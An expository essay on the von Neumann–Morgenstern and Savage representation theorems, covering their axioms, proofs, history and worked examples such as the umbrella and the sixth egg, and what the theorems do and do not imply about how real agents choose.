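# What the von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and complete-class theorems say about real agents

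## Preferences, utility and what a representation theorem is

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. An agent following this rule gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weights each number by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the largest total. Economists build models of behaviour on this rule, and most philosophers who work on rational choice treat it as the orthodox view, though some argue against it.

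Three results from the 1940s and 1950s seem to give expected-utility maximisation a special standing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about gambles with known probabilities, Leonard Savage proved one about choices where the probabilities aren't given, and Abraham Wald proved one about rules for deciding from statistical data. In each case, if preferences, or the ranking of decision rules, meet certain conditions, then numbers exist that describe them as expected-utility maximisation. Although the theorems are conditional, people often cite them as showing that any rational agent, or any sufficiently capable one, maximises expected utility. What can we infer from the existence of such numbers about how an agent will behave?

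### The parts of a decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. There are two states, rain and no rain. A state is a way the world might be, outside the walker's control, that affects how the choice turns out. There are three outcomes: dry but carrying an umbrella, dry with free hands, and wet. An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns a number to. In other problems it may be a sum of money or a history, meaning the full sequence of what an agent has observed and done.

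Taking the umbrella and leaving it at home are acts. In Savage's theory an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state, so "leave it" amounts to: wet if it rains, dry with free hands if it doesn't. Put the chance of rain at 0.6 and give the outcomes some utilities:

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, lugging it: 5 | dry, lugging it: 5 | 5 |
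| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it scores 5 whatever the weather, so taking it is better under the rule. With the probabilities fixed, leaving the umbrella is also a lottery, a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. The outcomes here are getting wet, with probability 0.6, and staying dry with free hands, with probability 0.4.

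The theorems start from the agent's preference relation, which is more basic than these numbers. For each pair of options, it records whether the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second. If the walker ranks A at least as high as B but doesn't rank B at least as high as A, she strictly prefers A. If she ranks each at least as high as the other, she is indifferent. She might also rank neither at least as high as the other, because she has no view on how they compare. The completeness axiom rules this out.

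### Three fruits, three numbers

The walker's utilities of 5 and 10 had no justification. A representation theorem justifies such numbers by building a utility function from an agent's preferences so that it matches them.

Suppose someone prefers cherries to bananas, bananas to apples, and cherries to apples. A utility function could assign 1 to the apple, 2 to the banana and 3 to the cherry. This function represents the person's preferences, which means only that one fruit has a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. The numbers 0, 1 and 50 would represent them equally well, as would −7, 2 and 2.1. Any three numbers in the right order will do, so the distances between them carry no information.

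For a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Transitivity means that whoever ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A. If a utility function exists, the preferences must have both properties because they match the order of its numbers. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large" is transitive. Conversely, if the preferences are complete and transitive, we can give each fruit a utility equal to the number of fruits, itself included, that it ranks at least as high as. The cherry gets 3, the banana 2 and the apple 1. By transitivity, a fruit ranked at least as high as another never has a smaller count. If it is strictly preferred, its count is larger, because it includes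 the fruit itself and the lower fruit's count does not.

Someone who prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas and apples to cherries has no utility function, because the number assigned to apples would have to be larger than itself. Someone who cannot compare cherries with apples has no utility function either, because any two numbers can be compared.

### Why gambles need more than a ranking

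Utilities that only rank outcomes can't be meaningfully averaged. Changing the walker's utilities from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8 keeps the ranking the same, with wet still worst and dry with free hands still best. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

The two sets of numbers imply different choices between gambles. In the original set, 5 is halfway between 0 and 10, so a walker with those utilities is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a coin flip between getting soaked and staying dry without it. In the replacement set, 4 is only a third of the way from 2 to 8, so a walker with those utilities would leave the umbrella behind if the chance of staying dry without it were better than one in three. The forecast puts that chance at two in five, so the first walker takes the umbrella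 and the second leaves it behind.

Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, turned this into a method of measurement. If an agent finds the middle outcome exactly as good as a lottery between the best and the worst, the probability of the best outcome in that lottery determines the middle outcome's position on the utility scale. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and changing them never alters which act has the higher expected utility.

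### "If and only if" and "as if"

A representation theorem is a proof that some numerical rule reproduces an agent's preferences if (and often only if) those preferences meet certain axioms. In the fruit example, the rule was that a higher number meant a higher rank. In the famous theorems, the rule ranks options by expected utility, and the axioms include further conditions on how preferences over risky options relate to one another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from preferences over lotteries, while Savage derives both utilities and probabilities from preferences over acts.

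Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences meet the axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising expected utility. Peterson notes in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* that a proof has to establish both directions. Pairwise preferences are therefore enough for an observer to find out whether someone maximises expected utility and, if so, with what utility function, even if the person cannot introspect one, as Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*. A single breach of an axiom also proves that no assignment of utilities to the outcomes, as described, will fit the person's preferences. Savage's theorem, as usually stated, goes in only one direction. Preferences that meet his axioms have an expected-utility representation, but preferences that break one of his more technical axioms may have one too.

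Neither theorem describes the mechanism by which an agent chooses. The cherry got its 3 because it ranked first, so it would be odd to say that it ranked first because it had a 3. The same holds for more elaborate utility functions. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, says that a function representing preferences only describes them in numbers, and that its existence neither explains nor justifies them. This is why an agent whose preferences meet the axioms is said to choose "as if" maximising expected utility. It may do so by habit, by rule of thumb or by actual arithmetic. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic without making it one.

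### From Bernoulli to Savage

The expected-utility rule is much older than the theorems. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a coin game that pays two guilders if heads first comes up on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The chance that heads first comes up on toss n adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 guilder to the average payout, which is therefore infinite, yet nobody will pay much to play. Bernoulli's answer, as Mongin (1997) recounts it in *Expected Utility Theory*, was that people weigh the utility of money, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of the amount. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the first theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, because he wanted a way to measure degrees of belief. By the early 1940s few economists still supported expected utility, according to Moscati in *The History and Methodology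 of Expected Utility*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it in their 1944 book on games, where they needed numerical utilities to evaluate randomised strategies, and they printed the proof of their theorem in the second edition of 1947. Between 1947 and 1950 Wald showed that, under certain conditions, the decision rules worth considering are those that do best on average for some assignment of probabilities to the states, or come as close as one likes to doing so. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) combined Ramsey's project with von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Savage had hoped to put traditional statistical inference on a new footing and admitted that the attempt had failed. Giocoli (2012), in *From Wald to Savage*, asks how a failed project in statistics became such a success in economics.

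### Three things people want from the theorems

Representation theorems have been developed and used for different purposes. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* traces its problems to attempts at "an exact description" of how individuals pursue maximum utility. Ramsey wanted a method of measurement, and many later readers have looked to Savage for advice. Buchak accordingly separates the descriptive, interpretive and normative uses of decision theory.

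The normative use concerns how one ought to choose. The usual argument needs three premises: that the axioms are requirements of rationality, that anyone who obeys them can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and that anyone who fits the representation really has the beliefs and preferences it attributes. The theorem proves only the second. Defenders of the first often argue that breaking the axioms can lead to losses. For example, the person who prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas and apples to cherries might swap an apple for a banana, swap the banana for a cherry, then pay a penny to swap the cherry for an apple, ending up with an apple again but a penny poorer. The argument has some force, but it relies on an assumption that is not part of any representation theorem, namely that people make every trade their preferences favour, one at a time, without looking ahead.

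The descriptive use concerns how agents actually choose, and its missing premise is empirical. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though both trips save $10. One can always rescue the theory by supposing that these shoppers enjoy a good bargain so much that they are maximising utility after all. But if "utility" includes every bias and impulse, the claim that people maximise it stops being interesting.

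In the interpretive use, we infer what an agent believes and wants from her preferences. Suppose someone would like to win a prize and doesn't care for its own sake how a coin lands. If she would rather have the prize ride on heads than on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Ramsey's method generalises that inference, assuming that preferences already obey the axioms. Nobody obeys them perfectly, so interpreters have to look at the whole pattern of an agent's choices. Buchak imagines a person who normally brings an umbrella when the forecast puts the chance of rain at 50% or more, but who once leaves it at home although rain is almost certain. It would be perverse to conclude from that one morning that she likes getting wet. Ramsey later replaced the psychological reading of his 1926 theory with a reading of probability as a condition of consistency, in a 1929 note called *Probability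 and Partial Belief*.

Predicting behaviour also requires a link between preference and choice. Some economists define preference as a disposition to choose. This definition guarantees the link, and it nearly guarantees completeness, since an agent who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which explains the choice when the agent acts on it. On that view, an agent may have to act without a preference, or may act against one.

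Even if the link holds and a walker's preferences satisfy every axiom, the theorem doesn't determine whether she will take the umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. A walker with utilities of 0, 5 and 10 takes it, a walker with 2, 4 and 8 leaves it, and both maximise expected utility. The axioms exclude certain combinations of choices, such as taking the umbrella at a 60% chance of rain and leaving it at 80%, but only while the outcomes and their utilities stay the same. If the walker has a wedding to get to on one of the two days, "wet" is no longer the same outcome on both.

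## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: choices between lotteries

The options in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Lottery p gives outcome x probability p(x). Getting an outcome for sure also counts as a lottery, one that gives that outcome probability 1.

We can also mix lotteries. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses two lotteries over the same three outcomes, with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The mixture 0.6p + 0.4q gives lottery p with probability 0.6 and lottery q with probability 0.4. The first outcome then has an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation for the other two outcomes gives the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

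By using this notation, we already assume that the agent doesn't care whether the odds come from two draws or one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this a separate axiom. They thought it came closer than any other axiom of theirs to excluding people who enjoy gambling for its own sake, who may well prefer two draws to one. They kept it because they thought economics had no psychology refined enough to do better.

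### The four axioms

Write p ≽ q when the agent ranks p at least as high as q, p ≻ q when she strictly prefers p, and p ~ q when she is indifferent. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, uses a version of the axioms that differs slightly from the original one and is easier to work with. Split into four, it looks like this:

| Axiom | In symbols, for all lotteries p, q and r | In words |
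|---|---|---|
| Completeness | p ≽ q or q ≽ p | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r | Rankings carry over from one pair to the next. |
| Continuity | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 | Some mixture of the best and the worst beats the middle lottery, and some other mixture loses to it. |
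| Independence | If p ≻ q, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r whenever 0 < α < 1 | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. |

The completeness axiom excludes anyone who can't compare some pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide between two options. They noted that without the axiom, utility would be a vector of several numbers instead of a single number, but they didn't develop that theory.

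Transitivity rules out a car buyer who prefers B to A because B is faster, C to B because C is safer, and A to C because A is prettier. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with these preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome replies that a fully described car can't become more or less desirable merely because of the car it is compared with.

Continuity excludes lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose someone cares first about staying alive, and about money only to break ties. She prefers living with $100 to living with nothing, and living with nothing to dying. Offer her a lottery that gives her $100 with probability α and kills her otherwise. However close α is to 1, she would rather have nothing for sure, so no α of the required kind exists. Her preferences are orderly, but recording them takes two numbers,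 the chance of survival and, to settle ties, the chance of the money. Fishburn calls the axiom "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than to any intuitive notion of rationality. He adds that it does have some common sense in it, and most people's behaviour bears him out. For example, anyone who drives across town to save $10 on groceries accepts a small chance of dying on the road for the sake of money.

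Independence rules out someone who prefers tea to coffee but prefers a coin flip between coffee and milk to a coin flip between tea and milk. The usual defence is that if the coin lands tails, she gets milk either way, and if it lands heads, she gets either tea or coffee, and she prefers tea. She therefore seems to have no reason to choose the flip with coffee. Yet independence is the axiom that people most famously violate, in a choice problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

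Breaking independence can also look reasonable. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it, yet strictly prefer tossing a coin to handing it to either. Independence implies that a half-and-half mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as each of them, so the parent seems to violate it. The standard reply is that a child getting the sweet after a fair toss and the same child getting it because the parent chose are different outcomes, and that the parent breaks no axiom once we list them separately.

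Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original book has no axiom called independence. They treated all equally good lotteries as a single object, a "utility", and then mixed those objects with one another. In doing so, they assumed that one may swap a lottery for an equally good one inside any mixture. Fishburn recounts that they took this step "without warning" in 1944 and made it clear only in the second edition.

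### The theorem and its proof

An agent's preferences between lotteries meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The expected utility of p is the sum Σ p(x)u(x) over all outcomes x. Another function u′ represents the same preferences if and only if u′ = au + b for some positive number a and some number b.

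It is easy to show that an agent who ranks lotteries by such averages satisfies the axioms. Any two averages can be compared, and "at least as large" is transitive, so the first two axioms hold. The average of a mixture of two lotteries is their averages mixed in the same proportions. So if p has a higher average than q, mixing the same share of r into both leaves p's mixture with the higher average, as independence requires. Continuity holds because, if the averages of p, q and r are in descending order, a mixture of p and r has a higher average than q when it is nearly all p and a lower one when it is nearly all r.

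The other direction builds the numbers. For finitely many outcomes it takes four steps.

1. Rank the outcomes, using completeness and transitivity, and pick a best one and a worst one. If the agent is indifferent between these two, she is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function will do. Otherwise, define a "ticket" with chance t as the lottery that gives the best outcome with probability t and the worst outcome with probability 1 − t.

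2. Show that a ticket with a higher chance is always better. Compare tickets with chances of 0.7 and 0.5. Both give the best outcome with probability 0.5 and the worst with probability 0.3. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, which goes to the best outcome in the first ticket and to the worst in the second. By independence, the agent prefers the first. The same argument works for any two chances.

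3. Find the ticket that matches each outcome. The best outcome matches the ticket with chance 1, and the worst matches the one with chance 0. Take an outcome x that lies strictly between them. By step 2, the tickets better than x all have higher chances than the tickets worse than x, so there is a boundary between the two groups. The ticket on the boundary can't be better than x. If it were, continuity would let us dilute it with a little more of the worst outcome and still have something better than x, although its chance would now lie below the boundary. By the same reasoning it can't be worse than x. Since the agent can compare them, she must be indifferent. Let u(x) be the chance on that ticket.

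4. Replace every outcome in a lottery by its matching ticket. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. What remains is a lottery between the best and the worst outcome alone. Its chance of the best one is Σ p(x)u(x), because p leads to x with probability p(x) and the matching ticket then pays out with probability u(x). So every lottery is exactly as good as a ticket whose chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and by step 2 the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher one.

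The last step requires independence for lotteries the agent is indifferent between, but the axiom in the table covers only strict preference. Fishburn derives the indifference version from the strict version and the remaining axioms.

The proof of uniqueness is shorter. Suppose u′ also represents the agent's preferences. She is indifferent between x and its ticket, so u′ must give both the same value: u′(x) = u(x) × u′(best) + (1 − u(x)) × u′(worst). This has the form au(x) + b, where b is u′(worst) and a is the positive difference u′(best) − u′(worst). The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, or of 1, 4 and 5, because both scales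 put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

Li wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is valid, but it covers only agents who are indifferent between all lotteries, because Li's continuity axiom applies even when the middle lottery is exactly as good as the best one. If the middle lottery is the best one, p, and r is a worse lottery, the axiom requires some mixture of p and r to be better than p. Independence makes every such mixture worse than p, so an agent who strictly prefers one lottery to another can't satisfy both axioms. Fishburn's version of the continuity axiom avoids this problem by requiring strict preference on both sides of the middle lottery.

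### Two agents and one choice

Two agents both rank outcome A above B and B above C. Agent 1 is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Agent 2 is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 for both agents, then u(B) is 0.6 for Agent 1 and 0.2 for Agent 2.

Each of them now has a choice between two lotteries. L gives A or C with probability 0.5 each. M gives A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.2.

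| | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | Expected utility of L | Expected utility of M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 | M |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 | L |

Like the two walkers with their umbrellas, both agents satisfy every axiom and rank the outcomes in the same order, yet they choose differently. The expected utility of M is 0.3 + 0.5u(B), so an agent chooses M if u(B) is above 0.4 and rejects it if u(B) is below 0.4, and the axioms allow either.

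The axioms do connect this choice to the agent's other choices. Once we know that Agent 1 is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A (with C otherwise), we can replace B with that lottery inside M. M's 0.5 chance of B then becomes an extra 0.3 chance of A and an extra 0.2 chance of C, so M is equivalent to a 60% chance of A. L gives only a 50% chance of A, so Agent 1 would break an axiom if she chose L over M. Her one indifference determines all her choices between lotteries over A, B and C. With ten outcomes, eight such indifferences would be enough, provided we also knew which outcomes were best and worst.

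Without any such measurement we can predict nothing, not even that the agent ranks A above C. By the easy direction of the proof, every assignment of numbers to outcomes gives preferences that satisfy the axioms. No single choice between two different lotteries can violate them, because some assignment always favors the chosen lottery. If an agent chooses p over q, we can give each outcome x the utility p(x) − q(x). The expected utility of p then exceeds that of q by Σ (p(x) − q(x))², which is positive unless the two lotteries are the same. For L and M, these utilities are 0.2 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. An agent with those utilities likes C best and B least, so its reasons for choosing L over M are quite different from Agent 2's, but someone who saw only that choice couldn't tell the two agents apart.

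The axioms also don't specify what the outcomes are. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that they might be entire trajectories, everything that happens from the first step to the last. The choice of outcomes matters in a dispute among statisticians. Some doctors may value a patient's recovery more if the patient would have died without the treatment than if she would have recovered anyway. In 2025 Gelman and Mikhaeil objected that utilities of this kind violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that the same preferences satisfy all the axioms if an outcome records what would happen to the patient under each treatment, and not only what did happen. Both sides have a point, since they are applying the theorem to different lists of outcomes. But the more detail each outcome includes, the fewer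 choices count as choices between the same things, and the less the axioms exclude.

### Utility is not felt satisfaction

Before 1944, economists used "utility" to mean the amount of satisfaction a person gets from something. Many of them assumed it meant the same in the new theory, and by Fishburn's account the confusion took about a decade to clear up. Several writers wished that von Neumann and Morgenstern had picked another word.

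Fishburn explains the difference with sums of money. Suppose a woman would be as pleased to go from nothing to $40 as from $40 to $100. Then $40 is halfway between nothing and $100 on a scale of her satisfaction. Because she dislikes risk, she might find a coin flip between nothing and $100 only as good as $30 for sure, which would put $30 halfway on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. Both scales rank sums of money in the same order, but they rank some gambles differently. Offered $35 or the coin flip, she takes the $35, whereas she would take the flip if she maximised her average satisfaction.

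A utility function of this kind reflects both how much someone likes an outcome and how she feels about risk, and her choices between lotteries don't separate the two. Agent 2's low number for B may mean that she thinks B is hardly better than C, or that she quite likes B but also loves taking risks.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern are partly to blame for the confusion. In one of their examples, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. If she would also rather have coffee than a coin flip between tea and milk, they suggest, this is a plausible basis for saying that her preference for coffee over milk exceeds her preference for tea over coffee, which sounds like a claim about strength of feeling. Yet they refused to start from judgements of strength, because they doubted that anyone could observe them reproducibly, whereas one can ask a person whether she would take the coffee or the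 coin flip. In the 1920s and 1930s, economists such as Frisch, Lange and Alt had argued instead that people compare the strength of their preferences all the time, and that one can state such comparisons precisely.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They compared it with temperature, which began as a ranking of warmer and colder bodies and later got a numerical scale from the behaviour of gases, not from how warm things feel. They also stressed that each utility scale applies to only one person. Two people might have identical preferences over every lottery between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other finds it the least bad of the three. The theorem therefore gives us no grounds for adding their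 utilities together.

### Advice or description

The philosopher Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, calls it very misleading to treat the theorem as an instruction to maximise your expected utility. If your preferences meet the axioms, you are already maximising it, and if they don't, you have no utility function whose expectation you could maximise. Agent 1's score of 0.6 for M, like the cherry's 3, comes from her preferences, so telling her to choose the higher score tells her to do what she would do anyway. The only norm Dreier finds in the theory is "Attend to the Axioms!"

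This seems right for an agent whose preferences are already complete, but real people's preferences seldom are. Someone may know how she feels about simple gambles between two outcomes and have no idea what to think of a pension plan with forty possible outcomes. She can use the simple gambles to assign utilities and then rank the plans by expected utility. The rule helps her extend the preferences she has to cases she hasn't considered, without violating independence.

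The forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility* reads the theorem more ambitiously, arguing that anyone with a consistent direction in which she is trying to steer the future must be an expected-utility maximiser. This is compatible with Dreier's point, but it assumes the steering rather than deriving it. The theorem gives a utility function for any preferences that satisfy the axioms, whether or not those preferences amount to steering towards anything. It also gives no reason to expect that a given agent will satisfy the axioms. Levine looks for a reason in competition, where agents with inconsistent preferences may lose out to others who exploit them, so that over time the survivors come to look like maximisers. This hypothesis about how agents arise needs separate evidence.

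Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggests thinking of the theorem as a result about compression. A full record of an agent's choices among N outcomes generally needs an entry for each pair, or N(N − 1)/2 entries, which is 45 for ten outcomes. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranked list of the ten is enough. With lotteries, there are infinitely many options to compare, so we can't list every pair. The theorem reduces the description to ten numbers, one for each outcome, from which anyone can work out the agent's choice between any two lotteries. It doesn't restrict what values those numbers take. Shah concedes that a single real number can have infinitely many digits.

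On Shah's reading, the theorem is most useful when outcomes depend on chance. If an agent always knows exactly what each action will lead to, she never has to choose between uncertain prospects, so the continuity and independence axioms don't constrain her choices, and she only needs a ranking of outcomes.

The theorem takes the probabilities in a lottery as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted on interpreting them as long-run frequencies, because an agent's personal estimates did not seem a firm enough basis for measuring utility. In a footnote, they noted that anyone who objected to frequencies could write down axioms for probability and preference together.

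## Savage's theorem: choices without given probabilities

Most choices don't come with probabilities. Nobody can look up the chance that a particular egg is rotten, or that a house will be worth more in five years. Leonard Savage took up such cases, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had left to others, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; revised edition 1972). He starts from an agent's preferences between acts and derives from them how likely she thinks each event is and how much utility each outcome has for her. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, say that many regard his theorem as "the crowning glory of decision theory".

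### The sixth egg

In Savage's example, five good eggs are in a bowl for an omelette, and a sixth lies unbroken beside it. The cook must either use the sixth egg or waste it. There are two states (the egg is good or it is rotten) and three acts.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
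| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

Savage calls the outcomes consequences, and a consequence can be anything that may happen to the person. An act is just its row in the table, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act.

The same format can represent further uncertainties and later choices. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette, each of the two states of the egg splits in two, making four states. If she also wonders what to do about breakfast if the omelette is ruined, "break it into the bowl" becomes several acts, such as "break it into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast". A complete plan counts as one act, so the agent decides only once.

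### The seven postulates

An event is a set of states. An event is null if the agent treats it as virtually impossible, so that what her acts would give her there never affects her preferences. With these terms, Savage's postulates are:

| Postulate | In a sentence |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. |
| P2 | If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, it makes no difference to their ranking what those shared consequences are. |
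| P3 | Learning that a non-null event has happened never changes how she ranks consequences. |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize. |
| P5 | She prefers some consequence to some other. |
| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on any one of them, to anything at all, leaves her preference as it was. |
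| P7 | If she ranks an act at least as high as every consequence that another act might give her, she ranks it at least as high as the other act, and likewise with "at most". |

P2 is what most people now mean by the sure-thing principle. Formally, take any event B and any acts f, g, f′ and g′ such that

- f(s) = g(s) and f′(s) = g′(s) for every state s outside B, and
- f(s) = f′(s) and g(s) = g′(s) for every state s in B.

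Then f ≽ g exactly when f′ ≽ g′. For example, let the acts be prizes that depend on an election:

| | Republican wins | Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|
| f | a week in Rome | $500 |
| g | a week in Oslo | $500 |
| f′ | a week in Rome | nothing |
| g′ | a week in Oslo | nothing |

Someone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. Within each pair, both choices give her the same thing if the Democrat wins, so only the first column should matter. Independence rests on the same idea, with a lottery's odds in place of the election.

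Savage motivates P2 with a businessman who is considering buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys. Apart from P1, Savage knew of no principle of choice outside logic that people accept so readily. He didn't make the businessman's reasoning a postulate because it mentions knowledge, which the theory has no term for. Instead, to find out whether someone prefers f to g given B, we make the two acts agree outside B and ask which she prefers. Under P2, her answer doesn't depend on how we make them agree.

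P3 limits how we may describe consequences at least as much as it limits what anyone may want. Someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic may prefer the bathing suit, then change her mind on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. This looks like a counterexample to P3, but Savage replies that buying the bathing suit is an act. The consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach holding a new racket while everyone else swims, and their ranking needn't change with the location.

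P6 takes over the role of continuity. Suppose the cook would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on the egg being rotten. She could toss a coin, not necessarily a fair one, so many times that any given sequence of heads and tails is extremely unlikely. She would then still prefer the bet on rain to one that pays if the egg is rotten or a given sequence comes up. Like continuity, P6 excludes anyone who won't accept even a tiny risk of death for money.

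Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, reports that Patrick Suppes counted all of Savage's seven postulates as requirements of rationality except P5 and P6, which are there to make the proof work. James Joyce also excluded completeness, since it isn't irrational to have no view on how two acts compare. Savage had considered doing without completeness, but guessed that this would be unproductive.

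### From bets to probabilities

The proof begins with bets. Suppose someone has taken a brown egg and a white egg from the refrigerator. We offer her a dollar if she names an egg that turns out to be good, and we promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so only the dollar depends on her guess. If she names the brown egg, she presumably thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one.

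Savage defines event A as more probable than event B for an agent if she would rather receive a prize when A happens than the same prize when B happens. P5 guarantees that there is a prize worth having, and P4 that she would bet on the same event whether the prize is a penny or a dollar. By P1, her ranking of events is complete and transitive. P2 makes the ranking behave like an inequality, which still holds when the same amount is added to both sides. Suppose she would rather bet on A than on B, and a third event D can't happen together with either. If both bets also pay the prize when D happens, she should still prefer the one with A.

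A ranking of events doesn't always determine their probabilities. If the only states are a good egg and a rotten one, and the cook would rather bet on good, her probability for good could be 0.6 or 0.9. With more states, there may be no probabilities that fit the ranking. In 1954 Savage left open whether every ranking of this kind on a finite set of states fits some assignment of probabilities. In the revised edition of his book, he reports that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found in 1959 that some don't.

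P6 solves both problems, because it lets us divide the states into as many nearly equally probable pieces as we like. We can then measure an event's probability by counting how many pieces it takes to match it. Suppose the cook tosses a coin ten times and thinks each of the 1,024 sequences equally likely. She would rather bet on the egg being good than on a list of 819 sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 820 than on the egg. Her probability that the egg is good is therefore between 819/1,024 and 820/1,024, or about 0.80. More tosses narrow the range, and in the limit only one number remains. Bruno de Finetti, whose work Savage built on, had assumed that the states can be divided into any number of equally probable events. Savage thought one might fairly call that "flagrantly ad hoc", and he found P6 easier to accept, although P6 implies de Finetti's assumption.

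### Utilities, and acts with infinitely many outcomes

Once events have probabilities, acts can be treated as lotteries. Savage proves that if two acts give the same finite list of consequences with the same probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them, whatever events the consequences depend on. A holiday that depends on the egg being good is worth as much to the cook as one that depends on some set of coin sequences with the same probability. He then shows that preferences between such acts satisfy independence, which follows mostly from P2, and continuity, which follows from P6. He then follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to get the utilities.

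P1 to P6 guarantee expected utility only for acts with finitely many possible consequences. Savage proves that they can't guarantee more by describing an agent whose consequences are the numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1. She values an act at its average plus a bonus. The bonus is the limit, as a margin shrinks to zero, of the probability that the consequence falls within that margin of 1. An act with finitely many consequences gets no bonus, because its largest consequence is a fixed distance below 1. She therefore maximises the average among those acts, but she doesn't for some acts with infinitely many consequences. She satisfies the first six postulates and violates P7. Adding P7 extends expected utility to all acts.

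Gilboa (1985), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, states the full theorem concisely. If an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there is exactly one finitely additive probability P, and a bounded utility function u that is unique apart from its zero and unit, such that for all acts f and g

f ≽ g exactly when the expected value of u(f(s)) under P is at least as large as that of u(g(s)).

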